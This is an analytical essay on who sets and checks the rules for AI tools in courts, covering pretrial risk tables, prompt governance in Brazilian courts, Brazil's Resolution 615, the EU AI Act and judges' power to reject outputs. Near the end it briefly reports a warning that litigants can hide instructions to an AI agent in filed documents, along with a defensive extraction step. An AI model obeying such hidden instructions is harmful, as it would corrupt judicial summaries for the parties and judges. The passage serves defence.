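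The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that courts in several US states use before trial, separates these choices unusually clearly. It is a weighted checklist, much simpler than a modern AI model. Staff enter nine facts, mostly about the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and each carries points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the designers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

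The points produce two scores, each from 1 to 6. According to the *PSA Scoring App*, which automates the calculation, one score predicts failure to appear and the other a new arrest. The tool may also flag a defendant as having an elevated risk of arrest for a violent crime. In *Implementing the PSA*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts use the tool, asks each jurisdiction to settle its own list of violent offences and tailor the scoring manual. Whether a defendant is flagged can therefore depend on whether the jurisdiction counts burglary as violent.

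To turn scores into a recommendation, a court needs a table that matches pairs of scores to levels of release and lists the conditions for each level, such as phone calls or meetings with pretrial staff. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* calls for a local policy team to write this table. The team usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, court administrators, and pretrial, detention and victim services staff. The US Justice Department's guidance, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Structured Decision-Making*, also recommends writing the table by consensus.

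The team has to write its first table without local results. Where the designers developed and tested the PSA, people who scored 1 on both scales succeeded about 90% of the time, but a new jurisdiction cannot know whether its own defendants will do the same. APPR asks teams to analyse their results and adjust the table. It also leaves detention out of the table, because the law determines who is eligible for detention and the table applies only after a judge has decided to release someone.

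The same scores can lead to different recommendations in different places. In 2015, Arizona's table added a defendant's scores for failure to appear and new arrest. A defendant with a 3 and a 2 had a total of 5, and the table recommended release without extra conditions, before any adjustment for the charge. For the same two scores, again before any adjustment, New Jersey's current table recommends monitoring with a monthly phone call. The effect of the violence flag also varies. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* raises the risk level by one if the flag is present. In New Jersey, the flag and a violent current charge together lead to a preliminary recommendation against release.

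The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2015), the charity that created the PSA, marked the Arizona table as its confidential property and forbade copying. New Jersey is more open, as its courts publish the table and the nine factors. According to a New Jersey Courts brochure, staff also read the PSA results aloud in court.

### Who adopted New Jersey's table

New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) sets out the state's current table in twelve steps. Unlike APPR's model, the table can recommend detention. A score of 6 on either scale produces a preliminary "No Release Recommended", New Jersey's version of the cut-off. The last step reduces this recommendation to close monitoring if the charge is too minor for the law to allow detention.

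Several steps depend on the charge instead of the scores. For a defendant who scores 4 on both scales, the grid recommends one phone call and one meeting a month. If the charge is for certain serious crimes, such as second-degree robbery, a later step raises this to a call and a meeting every other week. If the defendant is also charged with unlawfully possessing a handgun, the next step adds home detention or electronic monitoring. These changes result only from policy, because the defendant's estimated risk stays the same.

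Several bodies helped set New Jersey's pretrial release policy. The legislature put the Administrative Director of the Courts in charge of pretrial services and their risk assessments (Justia, *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, 2022). In 2017 the state Supreme Court approved a stricter table of release recommendations (New Jersey Courts, *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes*). Court administration had proposed the changes after discussions with the Attorney General's and Public Defender's offices, and the Arnold Foundation had contributed an analysis. Under the new table, thirteen weapons offences would lead to a recommendation against release, as would pending charges from two earlier releases.

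In 2022 the legislature passed a law requiring pretrial staff to recommend "no release" for certain gun charges, according to *Criminal Justice Reform*, a directive from the head of court administration (Grant, 2022). The law took effect when the governor signed it on 30 June, and the Supreme Court had revised its rule and the table by 2 August. The law also lets a judge treat this recommendation as prima facie evidence, which is sufficient unless outweighed, to overcome the presumption that a defendant should go free before trial. The judge must first find probable cause for the charge, and the state must still prove by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would be enough.

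The recommendation is an odd kind of evidence in these cases, because the table assigns "no release" before using the risk scores. It adds no information about the defendant beyond the charges. Prosecutors, who ask for detention, also largely choose the charges. The legislature could have attached the same legal effect to the charge itself, which would have made it clearer that this was a policy decision and not a finding about the defendant's risk.

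In November 2024, the Supreme Court made another change by order, creating a presumption that people accused of home invasion or residential burglary would face a warrant instead of a summons (New Jersey Courts, 2024). The revised table added both offences to those that lead to "no release" when the defendant also faces a firearm charge. Pretrial staff assess defendants held on a warrant, so the order affected both who would get a recommendation and what it would be.

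### Who writes the instructions for a summary or draft

Language models have no single cut-off, but a court can give them standing instructions, a prompt that somebody writes once and others reuse in many cases. In the roof case, a summary limited by such an instruction to the facts both sides accept would leave out the leak, which is what the case is about.

Brazilian courts have published some of their prompts. In *Assistente de Triagem* (2025), Santos, a judge at the Federal Regional Court of the 6th Region (TRF6), presents a prompt he wrote for sorting appeals there. He tells the model to read every document, identify the disputed questions and write a neutral report. The model may assign a case to no more than two areas of law, chosen from administrative, civil procedure, social security and tax. It must not look up outside law or cite legal scholarship, and it must keep to a fixed structure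 whatever the user asks. The output begins with a warning that someone must check it before use.

These are sensible instructions for a chamber that mostly hears this kind of case, but they have legal effects. Santos wants the reports to form a database for finding similar cases. An environmental dispute might enter it as plain administrative law and not turn up in a later search. The ban on outside sources should reduce invented precedents, but it also stops the summary from mentioning a binding precedent that both lawyers overlooked.

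TRF6's *Assistente virtual para elaboração de votos em embargos de declaração* (2025) drafts an appeal judge's opinion on motions that ask a court to correct an omission, contradiction or unclear passage in its own judgment. Under its prompt, the model may not skip steps, add unauthorised analysis or suggest law that the user has not supplied. These restrictions make drafts predictable. But if the complaint is that the court ignored a medical report, and the clerk doesn't load the report, the model is unlikely to identify that the complaint is right.

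The state court of Ceará (TJCE), in north-eastern Brazil, has a formal approval process for prompts. Its *Manual do Usuário* (2025) allows any user to write a prompt for the court's shared library. A technical reviewer checks that the prompt is clear and workable, and a second checks that it is legally suitable, complies with internal policy and fits the court's "business" objectives. Reviewers cannot approve their own prompts. Only the author can edit a prompt, and the approved version stays available until a new one passes both reviews. Administrators can withdraw a prompt from the library.

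This arrangement separates legal from technical approval better than most do, although the manual doesn't require the legal reviewer to be a judge. It also controls the prompt library more than how prompts are used. Users copy prompts into whichever AI system they choose, so nothing prevents a clerk from deleting an inconvenient line first. Users also rate prompts from one to five stars, and a prompt that produces short, convenient summaries could become popular even if they leave out too much.

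CNJ's *ApoIA* (2025) describes a tool for courts across Brazil that selects a case's main documents by looking for patterns, before a model summarises them. If the pattern misses a late witness statement, a better prompt cannot recover it. Users can also compare prompts and models on sets of test cases, with an AI grading the results, so whoever writes those tests partly decides what counts as a good summary. For headnotes, the short summaries at the top of published judgments, ApoIA relies on a human check by the court unit responsible for them.

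Other courts leave more to the individual judge. The drafting tool at Rio de Janeiro's state court (TJRJ) draws on the case papers and on documents that users put in their own folders, according to the court's *Guia Rápido do Usuário*. A judge who loads earlier judgments will probably get drafts that resemble them. This reduces pressure to follow colleagues but may make it harder to notice a bad habit. A profile by the vendor Thomson Reuters describes a US judge, Braswell, who sets standing instructions for her chambers and forbids her clerks to delegate core judgment to AI. In *AI in Chambers*, Schlegel (2025) offers other judges the framework he developed for his own work on a Louisiana appeal court. He says that it is neither official policy nor a substitute for court-approved protocols, and he wishes every court had a technologist on staff.

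Brazil's national AI committee planned to include its guidance on prompts in a wider plan for monitoring AI use. According to minutes from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), the committee was considering links to an index of courts' technology management and to the CNJ's awards for courts. Those links would encourage courts to write better prompts without compelling them, but could also push judges towards whatever the index measures. Controlling a prompt's wording does not fully control the output, because a vendor can update the underlying model, and the same prompt may then produce a different summary.

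### Who should make these choices

Judges have a strong claim to set these rules because they know which facts matter in law and have to defend the result in their reasons. In Los Angeles, judges and court attorneys helped write the checklist for the default-judgment tool. But letting judges set a cut-off brings back the conflict between individual and institutional independence. If each judge chose their own, a defendant with a 25% chance of missing court might be flagged in one courtroom but not in another. If senior judges set one for everyone, they may later have to rule on their own work, as New Jersey's Supreme Court would if a defendant challenged the table it had approved.

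A legislature has a better claim to set the rules when the choice is mainly about how much liberty to trade for safety. Legislators debate in public, and voters can remove them. New Jersey's gun law, whatever its faults, set out the charges for anyone to read. The weakness is that the public can see when a released defendant misses court or commits a crime, but detention prevents anyone from finding out which detained defendants would have come back. This pushes elected officials towards strictness. It may also influence the Supreme Court, since the 2017, 2022 and 2024 changes all made New Jersey's table stricter.

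Statutes also change too slowly to govern the wording of prompts, though a legislature could set a general requirement, such as including each party's main arguments in every summary. A rule committee could handle the detail by publishing a proposed cut-off with figures like those in the example, inviting comments and reviewing the results each year. New Jersey has used a similar body to review its pretrial system. In 2023 its Chief Justice chaired a 26-member committee that included the Attorney General, the Public Defender and representatives of police chiefs, prosecutors and sheriffs (New Jersey Courts, 2023). The committee's 31 recommendations included giving more consideration to detaining repeat offenders and people accused of car theft. The membership of such a committee matters because police and prosecutors can easily outnumber the defence.

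Technical teams know whether the data support a distinction and whether a model follows an instruction. An instruction such as "Include all relevant evidence" may satisfy a lawyer but give a model little guidance. Technical teams can also fix a fault the same day, while a committee might leave it in place until its next meeting. But technical staff have no special insight into how much unnecessary detention is acceptable, so they should calculate the consequences of each possible cut-off and let someone else choose.

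Choices that look purely technical, like ApoIA's selection of documents, are harder to assign. A reasonable test is whether a change could alter whom the tool flags, what it recommends, or which facts and arguments reach the judge. If so, a body with legal authority should decide, using the technical team's figures. The team can make other changes itself and record them. Resolution 615 would support this division. It calls for development teams that include lawyers and technologists, and it requires a plain-language record of the decisions made in building high-risk tools. It also gives the Bar Association, public lawyers, prosecutors and defenders access to a tool's parameter settings.

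A shared setting influences many judges at once, whoever chooses it. Lowering the cut-off from 40% to 20% flags 300 more people in every thousand before a judge opens any of their files. A summary template can also influence how judges see the facts, and if the appeal court uses the same template, it may overlook what the trial judge overlooked.

Defenders of common settings can reply that judges already have private cut-offs, which they apply unevenly. Lawyers can challenge a published cut-off, and a court can correct it for everyone. APPR values this consistency and advises courts to limit the kinds of cases in which they depart from the table, so that departures remain exceptions. That is good advice for deciding how often someone should phone a pretrial officer, but it becomes risky if judges treat their own doubts about a recommendation as a breach of policy.

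The effect depends on how judges respond, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. Courts can reduce the steering by giving judges the estimate and the rule as well as the label. "A 25% chance of missing court, above this county's 20% cut-off" gives a judge more to consider than "high risk". For language models, the equivalent is letting judges read the standing instructions behind a summary. Article 32 of Resolution 615 similarly requires that users have access to the premises and method behind an AI output.

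## Testing, records and incident reports

Once a court has approved a tool and set rules for its use, someone has to check that it works on the court's own cases and notice if it stops working. The vendor knows most about the model, the technical team can run tests and keep records, and court administration supervises both. A judge sees one output at a time and is therefore unlikely to discover that a summary tool leaves out important evidence in one case in thirty.

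Brazil's Resolution 615 covers testing, records and incident reports in unusual detail. It binds every court except the Supreme Federal Court (Tamer, 2025, *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*), so it doesn't cover that court's VICTOR system. The other courts had until March 2026 to make their existing tools comply. The resolution often requires a document without specifying who must act on it, so the last column below lists the people who most need to read each one.

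| Step | What goes in | What record comes out | Who needs to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Planned and possible uses, sensitive data, effect on rights | Risk rating | National AI committee, which can change it |
| Test | Past cases like the court's own | Error rates, by type of error | Administrators who approve the tool, judges who use it |
| Document | Design choices, data sources, known limits | Plain-language description; impact assessment if high-risk | Judges, lawyers, the public |
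| Register | Purpose, supplier, version | Entry on Sinapses, the national platform | The committee, other courts |
| Log | Each use of the tool | Automatic record of use | Technical team, auditors |
| Monitor | Logs, judges' corrections, repeated tests | Periodic report | Administrators |
| Report a fault | Description, causes, remedy | Incident report within 72 hours | The committee, judges who relied on the output |
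| Suspend or retire | Findings about the fault | Reasons for withdrawal | The committee, other courts with the same tool |

### Is drafting low-risk?

The resolution's annex lists five high-risk purposes and eight low-risk ones. The high-risk purposes include weighing evidence, profiling people's behaviour and reaching conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. The low-risk purposes include transcription, summaries, anonymisation and producing text to help a judge write a decision. The CNJ requires such drafts to follow the judge's instructions, especially on the merits, and requires the judge to supervise the work and settle the final version.

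A tool rated high-risk needs an impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring, while one rated low-risk needs only periodic review. Article 20 also forbids courts to use private or external language models for any high-risk purpose. If drafting were rated high-risk, no court could use a commercial model for it, so a court that has already bought one has a strong reason to call it a drafting aid.

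Whether a language model is drafting or deciding depends more on the instruction than on the tool. If the judge in the roof case tells the model that the homeowner owes £2,500, because the leak is real but repairable, and asks for a judgment saying so, the model is drafting. If the judge types only "Draft a judgment in this claim", the model has to choose a winner and a sum, which is a high-risk purpose. The two requests may produce almost the same page, but the court rated the tool before anyone typed either of them.

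Even the first request leaves the model some choices, because justifying £2,500 requires selecting evidence and deciding how much weight to give the photographs. The best defence of Brazil's line is that it matters who reached the conclusion first. Carnat's *Automation as Delegation of Power* cites Liu and Li's research on judges in Shenzhen, China, who decided the case first, had a language model generate reasoning for their decision and then revised that reasoning.

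The technical team could make the line firmer by designing the tool not to draft until the judge has entered the result and the main findings. The log would then show who decided what. Without such a control, the low rating depends on every user giving the right sort of instruction.

### Testing and registering a version

A vendor's test results may be a poor guide to how a tool will perform on a court's cases. A model that summarises commercial contracts well may do badly with a builder's handwritten invoice and photographs of a ceiling. Under the resolution, data for high-risk tools should represent the people affected and the local context, "whenever technically possible". The resolution also directs the national committee to set standard audit methods, so that courts audit every tool before use where they can.

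Judges should choose the test files, because they know which omissions would have changed a result, and the technical team should run the tool on them exactly as it would run in practice. They also need to test enough files. If a team checks 100 summaries and finds no serious omission, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a common statistical rule of thumb. A court that produces 1,000 summaries a month could then have about 30 with a serious omission. Tests should also cover whether parties and lawyers can understand the output. Tamer imagines a tool that writes case reports quickly but in a form they struggle to understand, and advises caution until the court has improved it.

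The court must then document the tool it has built. For a high-risk tool, the record must explain in plain language the tool's purpose, how it works and the design decisions behind it. The impact assessment continues for as long as the tool is in use. Where possible, it should involve the public and representatives of the Bar Association, prosecutors and public defenders. The court publishes the conclusions on Sinapses. Outside readers are valuable because the court is otherwise assessing its own tool.

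A court must register a high-risk tool before development starts, but can register a low-risk one at any time before it goes into use. If a licence prevents the court from depositing the source code, it must list the models, databases and other components, with their versions and suppliers. The court must also update the registration for each relevant new version of a high-risk tool. The committee found in 2025 that few courts were using Sinapses, so these duties may not have been widely met in practice.

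Article 21 puts some of this information on the judge's screen by requiring the main page of an electronic case system to show which models it uses, their versions, their registration codes and the date of the last update. Courts must review the list at least once a year and whenever a model changes significantly. A model's version number doesn't record changes to the standing prompt, the settings or the legal database, any of which can change a summary even if the model stays the same. The technical team should give those changes version numbers too.

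### Logs, monitoring and faults

The resolution requires systems to label AI-generated material in their logs, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. High-risk tools must also record their operation automatically, where technically possible, so that the court can check accuracy and look for discrimination or misuse. However, Article 20 requires a court's suppliers to offer the option of deleting prompts or not storing them. A court can follow both rules by logging each use separately from the judge's prompts, but if the prompts are gone, an investigator may know that a tool failed without being able to reproduce the failure. Keeping the prompts under judicial control for a limited period seems better than deleting them at once.

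Logs are of little use if nobody reads them. Article 39 requires courts to publish the names of the people responsible for carrying out the work and accounting for it, along with the costs, the results and the risk of errors. But a name doesn't show that the person has the authority to act. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published for businesses by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, makes this point about organisational charts. It calls for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating the problem and a record of what happened. A court could apply this by, for example, naming the administrator who must pause a summary tool if omissions exceed 5% in the monthly sample.

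Under Article 40, the national committee monitors breaches "without disciplinary character". This should make staff more willing to admit that they loaded the wrong database or skipped a test. But the same article lets the committee pass its findings to another body, which may take action, so a technician might still hesitate to report their own mistake.

Courts must report adverse events to the committee within 72 hours of identifying them. The report describes the incident, its causes and the corrective measures. The article defines an adverse event as one that harms the system's operation, data security or the provision of services. A leak of case files clearly qualifies. A summary that omits the homeowner's photographs harms neither the system's operation nor data security, so it qualifies only if a defective summary harms the provision of services. It is sensible to read the definition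 that way, but the committee should confirm this reading because omissions may be the most common serious fault in a summary tool.

Another weakness is that the deadline starts when the court identifies the event, so a court that monitors badly will report fewer incidents. Three days may also be enough to describe a fault but not to explain why a language model produced it. The article doesn't mention a provisional report or a later update, and a technical team under pressure may offer the first plausible cause. A short notice within three days and a fuller account some weeks later would work better.

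A court must correct, suspend or withdraw a tool that breaches the resolution's principles, but the resolution doesn't say who may switch it off. The technical team can act fastest, so administrators should authorise the team in advance to suspend a tool for a few days. The body that approved the tool should decide on permanent withdrawal. Courts should preserve the evidence when they withdraw a tool. They must normally keep a copy of the data behind each relevant version. If storage is a problem, they must still keep it for at least a year after that version becomes obsolete.

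### Providers and deployers in the EU

The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In most courts the vendor will be the provider and the court will be the deployer, but a court that builds a tool and puts it into service under its own name is both.

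Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III, point 8, covers systems meant to help courts with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying the law to a particular case. Although the Annex joins these two kinds of help with "and", either is enough to make a system high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission took comments on the draft until July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

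A system on the list can still escape the high-risk class if it does no profiling and its task is limited. It might perform a narrow procedural step, improve work that a person has finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepare material for someone else to assess. The results differ from Brazil's:

| Use | Brazil | EU, under the Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
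| Transcribing a hearing | Low risk, if a responsible person reviews the text | Not high-risk |
| Sorting claims by type | Low risk, under human supervision | Exempt, unless the tool also recommends whether to admit a claim |
| Summarising a case file | Low risk, under human supervision | Probably high-risk if the tool identifies legal issues or selects key arguments |
| Polishing a judge's own text | Low risk, if the result stays materially the same | Exempt |
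| Drafting a judgment from the file | Low risk, if the judge instructs and finalises | High-risk, even for small claims |
| Reaching a conclusion on law and facts | High risk | High-risk |

Brazil and the EU disagree most about drafting tools because they treat human supervision differently. In Brazil, supervision by the judge helps to make a drafting tool low-risk. The European Commission says that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so adding a human check doesn't lower its risk class. Supervision is one of the duties that follow from a high-risk rating. The European approach is safer because it doesn't assume, when classifying a tool, that judges will check its output well.

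The draft also prevents a provider from avoiding the rules by splitting a tool into harmless parts. Extracting facts from claims may be exempt as preparation. But if the same system then finds similar cases and suggests text for the decision, the Commission assesses these functions together and treats the combination as high-risk. In Brazil, by contrast, a task that only prepares for a high-risk one is low-risk.

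Some of the draft's exclusions are harder to defend. Under the draft, a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence is not high-risk as long as it draws no conclusions. But a language model must choose which events to include, and omitting the homeowner's first complaint about the roof could affect the result. The Commission also treats software that assigns cases by workload and specialisation as administrative, although the dispute over Poland's allocation system shows how much such software can affect judicial independence.

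The provider decides whether its system is exempt from the rules for high-risk systems and documents the reasons. Carnat objects that no outside party has to check this decision before the court starts using the system. National authorities can reassess it later, but until then a tool that influences judges may have none of the high-risk safeguards. She also doubts that "material influence" on a judge's reasoning, which is part of the test for exemption, is easy to measure. A careful court could ask for the provider's written assessment before signing the contract.

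### The court's duties as deployer

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. A court that deploys one must follow the provider's instructions, make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and assign competent people to oversee the system. It must also monitor the system and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. As a public authority, a court may not use a high-risk system that is not in the EU database.

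If the court has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the national supervisory authority without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authority. Neither this article nor Brazil's 72-hour rule requires anyone to tell the judges who have already relied on the faulty output. Court administration should add that step to its procedure, since those judges may still have time to correct a draft.

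The court must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for a court, since an appeal in the roof case might take a year, and by then the log that identified the summary tool's version could be gone. A court should keep its logs at least until the time for appeals has passed. It should also make sure that it has the logs, since a cloud vendor may be storing them instead.

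Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. According to Carnat, the assessment covers how and how often the court will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will supervise the system, and what will happen if a risk materialises, including how to complain. A court can rely on the provider's existing assessment but must update it when circumstances change. The assessment is more useful if the court works through its own cases. An administrator can do more with a finding that the tool misses photographs attached to emails than with a warning that inaccurate summaries may affect litigants.

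National authorities supervise these duties. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the EU's AI Office is not responsible for AI systems used in the administration of justice. This leaves each country to reconcile outside supervision with judicial independence.

None of the duties for high-risk court systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in producing technical standards. Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that starts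 using a drafting tool in November 2027 could have more than two and a half years before the duties apply, unless a major redesign brings them forward.

### When a court becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a court takes on a provider's duties, even if it did not build the system, when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The provider's duties are much heavier than the deployer's and include risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system complies with the Act.

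The change of purpose matters most for general products such as Copilot and ChatGPT, which many European courts already use. Carnat sees an apparent gap, because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose and these products have no single purpose. The European Commission's draft narrows the gap by counting high-risk uses as part of a product's intended purpose if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

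A vendor that wants to avoid the high-risk rules therefore has good reason to state clearly in all its materials that its product is not intended for judicial decisions. If a judge then uses the product to apply the law to a case, the court may have changed its purpose and become the provider. Carnat thinks an individual judge could hardly perform a provider's duties, and assigns them to the public authority that introduced the system, such as the ministry of justice. This is reasonable when the authority supplied the product. It works less well when a judge has used a private account against the court's policy, or when the judiciary buys its own technology without the ministry's involvement. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could address these cases.

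Until then, a lawyer should review some ordinary changes before the technical team makes them. Putting the court's name on a vendor's drafting tool could make the court a provider, although a contract can allocate a provider's duties differently. Connecting a general assistant to case files, with a standing prompt to propose a result, could also make the court a provider.

### What the vendor contract should cover

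Most of these duties depend on information only the vendor has. If a court becomes a provider, Article 25 of the AI Act requires the original provider to cooperate with it, unless that provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and technical access they will give. The 2026 amendment made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. A court that remains a deployer has to secure most of what it needs through its own contract.

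Audit access often conflicts with trade secrets. Resolution 615 allows an audit without unrestricted access to source code, provided there are other ways to control the use of data and automated decisions. For a language model, the court loses little by this, because reading the code would not reveal why the model left out a photograph. The court gains more from the right to run its own test files on the exact version it uses, at any time, and to see the vendor's list of known faults. For a scoring tool, the court should also insist on seeing the variables and formulas behind a score, which the vendor can state. Carnat notes that meaningful transparency requires them.

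The contract should also specify what happens to court data. In Brazil, a vendor may use data from court users only for expressly authorised purposes, and nobody may train a model on confidential data without first anonymising them at source. The court's data must stay separate from other customers' data. For services that feed users' data back into the model, Article 30 allows courts to share data after either anonymising them or pseudonymising them (replacing names with codes). Pseudonymising is weaker because the remaining details can still identify people, as when a file about a leaking roof includes the homeowner's address.

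Resolution 615 sets ten conditions for courts that buy generative AI, but none expressly requires the vendor to tell the court when the model changes. The closest condition requires the vendor to offer up-to-date documentation where it is available. The court must still show its users the current version, and it can do so reliably only if the vendor reports each change.

Suppose a court tests a summary tool on 200 old files. Some summaries contain an invented fact and others omit something important, but none does both. The vendor later replaces the model without telling the court. If the court had repeated its test, it would have found this:

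| Result in 200 files | Tested version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an invented fact | 20 | 4 |
| Summaries with an important omission | 6 | 18 |
| All faulty summaries | 26 | 22 |

The vendor could truthfully call the update an improvement, because it produces fewer faulty summaries. But the court approved the tool on the basis that every sentence in a summary links to its source. Judges who follow the links will catch an invented fact, but there is no link to a photograph that the summary leaves out. At 1,000 summaries a month, the number with an important omission rises from about 30 to about 90, while the court's test report still gives the old figure. The update therefore weakens the safeguard that the court chose because of those test results.

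A better contract would give the court a month's notice of any new model and let it keep using the tested version while it repeats the tests. Vendors can reasonably object that old versions cost money to run and may contain security flaws. An exception for urgent security fixes, with notice on the same day, would address the security concern. A small court may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a large company, which is another reason to buy centrally. If it has the staff to maintain an open model, it could also run one on its own servers and decide when to update it.

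The contract should also require the vendor to attach a version number to every output. If the court learns of the update three months late, staff can then use the log to find the summaries that came from the new model and check those in open cases first.

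## The judge's right to reject an output

Tests can show a court how often a summary tool leaves something out, but only someone who reads the file can discover that a particular summary omits, for example, a homeowner's photographs. That discovery is useful only if the reader is free to act on it. Most rules on AI in courts grant judges this freedom in a sentence or two, which may cover several different powers.

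### Four powers

A judge might want to avoid using a tool, disregard or edit one of its outputs, or have the tool stopped for everyone. The power to disregard an output is the most secure because it follows from the authority to decide the case. If a tool recommends that a homeowner pay £2,500, the judge can award a different sum without anyone's permission.

Avoiding a tool is harder than rejecting its output. A judge can choose not to use an AI research assistant, but sorting software processes a claim before it reaches the judge, and a pretrial score is already in the file when the hearing starts.

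How a judge can edit an output depends on what it is. A judge can rewrite a draft freely. Changing a risk score from 4 to 3 would be inventing a number, so the judge should instead be able to have input errors, such as a wrong date of birth, corrected and the score recalculated. The parties and the appeal court rely on a transcript as a record of the evidence, so if the software has dropped a "didn't", the judge should have someone check the recording and should tell both sides about the correction.

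Whoever approved or runs a tool has the power to stop it for everyone. This is reasonable, since fifty judges shouldn't lose a tool because one colleague dislikes it. But judges are often the first to see a fault, so they need at least the power to start a review. A court could require its technical team to examine, within, say, two working days, any output that a judge reports, and to tell the judge what it found.

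The main legal texts cover these powers unevenly:

| Power | EU AI Act | Brazil's Resolution 615 | China's 2022 Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to use the tool | Yes, in a particular situation | Not stated | Yes, for every user |
| To disregard an output | Yes | Yes | Yes, since outputs are only for reference |
| To edit an output | Yes, by overriding or reversing it | Yes, for the judge in charge of the case | Not stated |
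| To stop the tool | The overseer can halt it; the court must suspend it if it presents a risk | The court can suspend or end it | Users can leave it, but no one has a stated power to stop it for others |

Article 14(4) of the AI Act comes closest to a full list of what a judge needs in order to reject an output. A provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it with a stop button or similar control. These are product design duties, which apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and they give a judge no obvious claim against a court president who complains that the judge overrides the system too often. For that, the judge would have to rely on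 national rules about judicial independence. The duties cover only high-risk systems and don't apply until December 2027.

The Act also does not require the overseer to be the judge. Under Article 26, the court chooses overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it chose only an administrator, someone with no authority to decide the case would have the power to reverse an output. Courts should have each judge oversee the outputs in their own cases, and make administrators or technical staff responsible for halting the system.

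The CNJ's Resolution 615, which addresses courts directly, bans results that nobody can change (Article 10(I)). Article 32 goes further by providing that no output binds the user and that no system may restrict or replace the user's final authority. Article 34 requires court systems, where applicable, to let the judge in charge modify anything AI produces. The users in Article 32 include court staff, so a clerk may also correct a summary before the judge sees it. That will usually help, but the judge ought to be able to see what the clerk changed.

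The resolution doesn't expressly let a judge refuse to use a tool. Article 19 permits judges to use generative AI without requiring it, but a court could probably still make every judge run a check for binding precedents, as long as the judge could ignore the result. A judge who wants a tool restricted can presumably ask the national committee to raise the tool's risk rating.

China's written policy grants the widest right to reject an AI output. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which set policy for all Chinese courts, allow all users to decline AI's help or stop using it at any time. They also forbid AI to replace the judge, however far the technology advances. The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial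 responsibility, according to Caixin Global (2026).

But point 10 of the same Opinions encourages courts to develop warnings about judgments that deviate from the usual result, and point 5 allows managers as well as judges to refer to AI outputs. A court leader who receives such a warning is also a user. A judge can close the research assistant, but the right to choose doesn't clearly allow the judge to switch off a warning that goes to someone else.

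### What makes the right usable

Rejecting an output takes time, and courts usually hope to save time by using AI. Shenzhen's courts built an AI system in 2024 that now covers 85 procedures, from filing to drafting. The South China Morning Post reports that each judge there handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens more cities are to get the system. For a judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year and does nothing but decide cases, the average time per case would have fallen from about four hours to two hours and 40 minutes. Judges presumably spent less time typing, but the figures don't show how much less time they spent reading.

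The risk grows if administrators make the new average a target. A judge who accepts the drafts will meet it, while one who often rewrites them may not, even though nobody has told either judge what to decide. A fairer target would be based on the time judges need to check an output properly, which the court can measure during its pilot.

Judges also need the original documents. Meng and Liu (孟 and 刘, 2026) wrote *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide to AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves), for a joint project of Shenzhen's Intermediate Court and three research institutions. They warn that a party can hide instructions to the AI in a document, a scanned image or a recording. Their guide therefore forbids courts, in principle, to give an agent raw case papers before a separate step has extracted the contents in structured form. This is a sensible defence, but the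 agent's summary then rests on an extract, and a judge who compares the summary only with that extract will not notice if the extraction lost a photograph.

A judge's ability to reject an output also depends on the design of the screen. Meng and Liu want systems to block "judgment suggestions" and one-click conclusions, and to require a person's confirmation at every key decision. These rules go further than most, but confirmation can become just another button to click. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports that judges in one court in Jiangsu province described their drafting platform as "multiple-choice justice", with little room to add their own views before the text became final. An editable screen should link each statement to its source, keep the original beside the judge's version, and let the judge reject an output in no more clicks than it takes to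 accept it.

Training often covers how to get a good output from a tool, but judges also need practice in spotting a bad one, using case files where the trainers know what the tool left out. If the court has found that the current version of the tool omits something important in 9% of summaries, its judges should know that figure and have seen examples.

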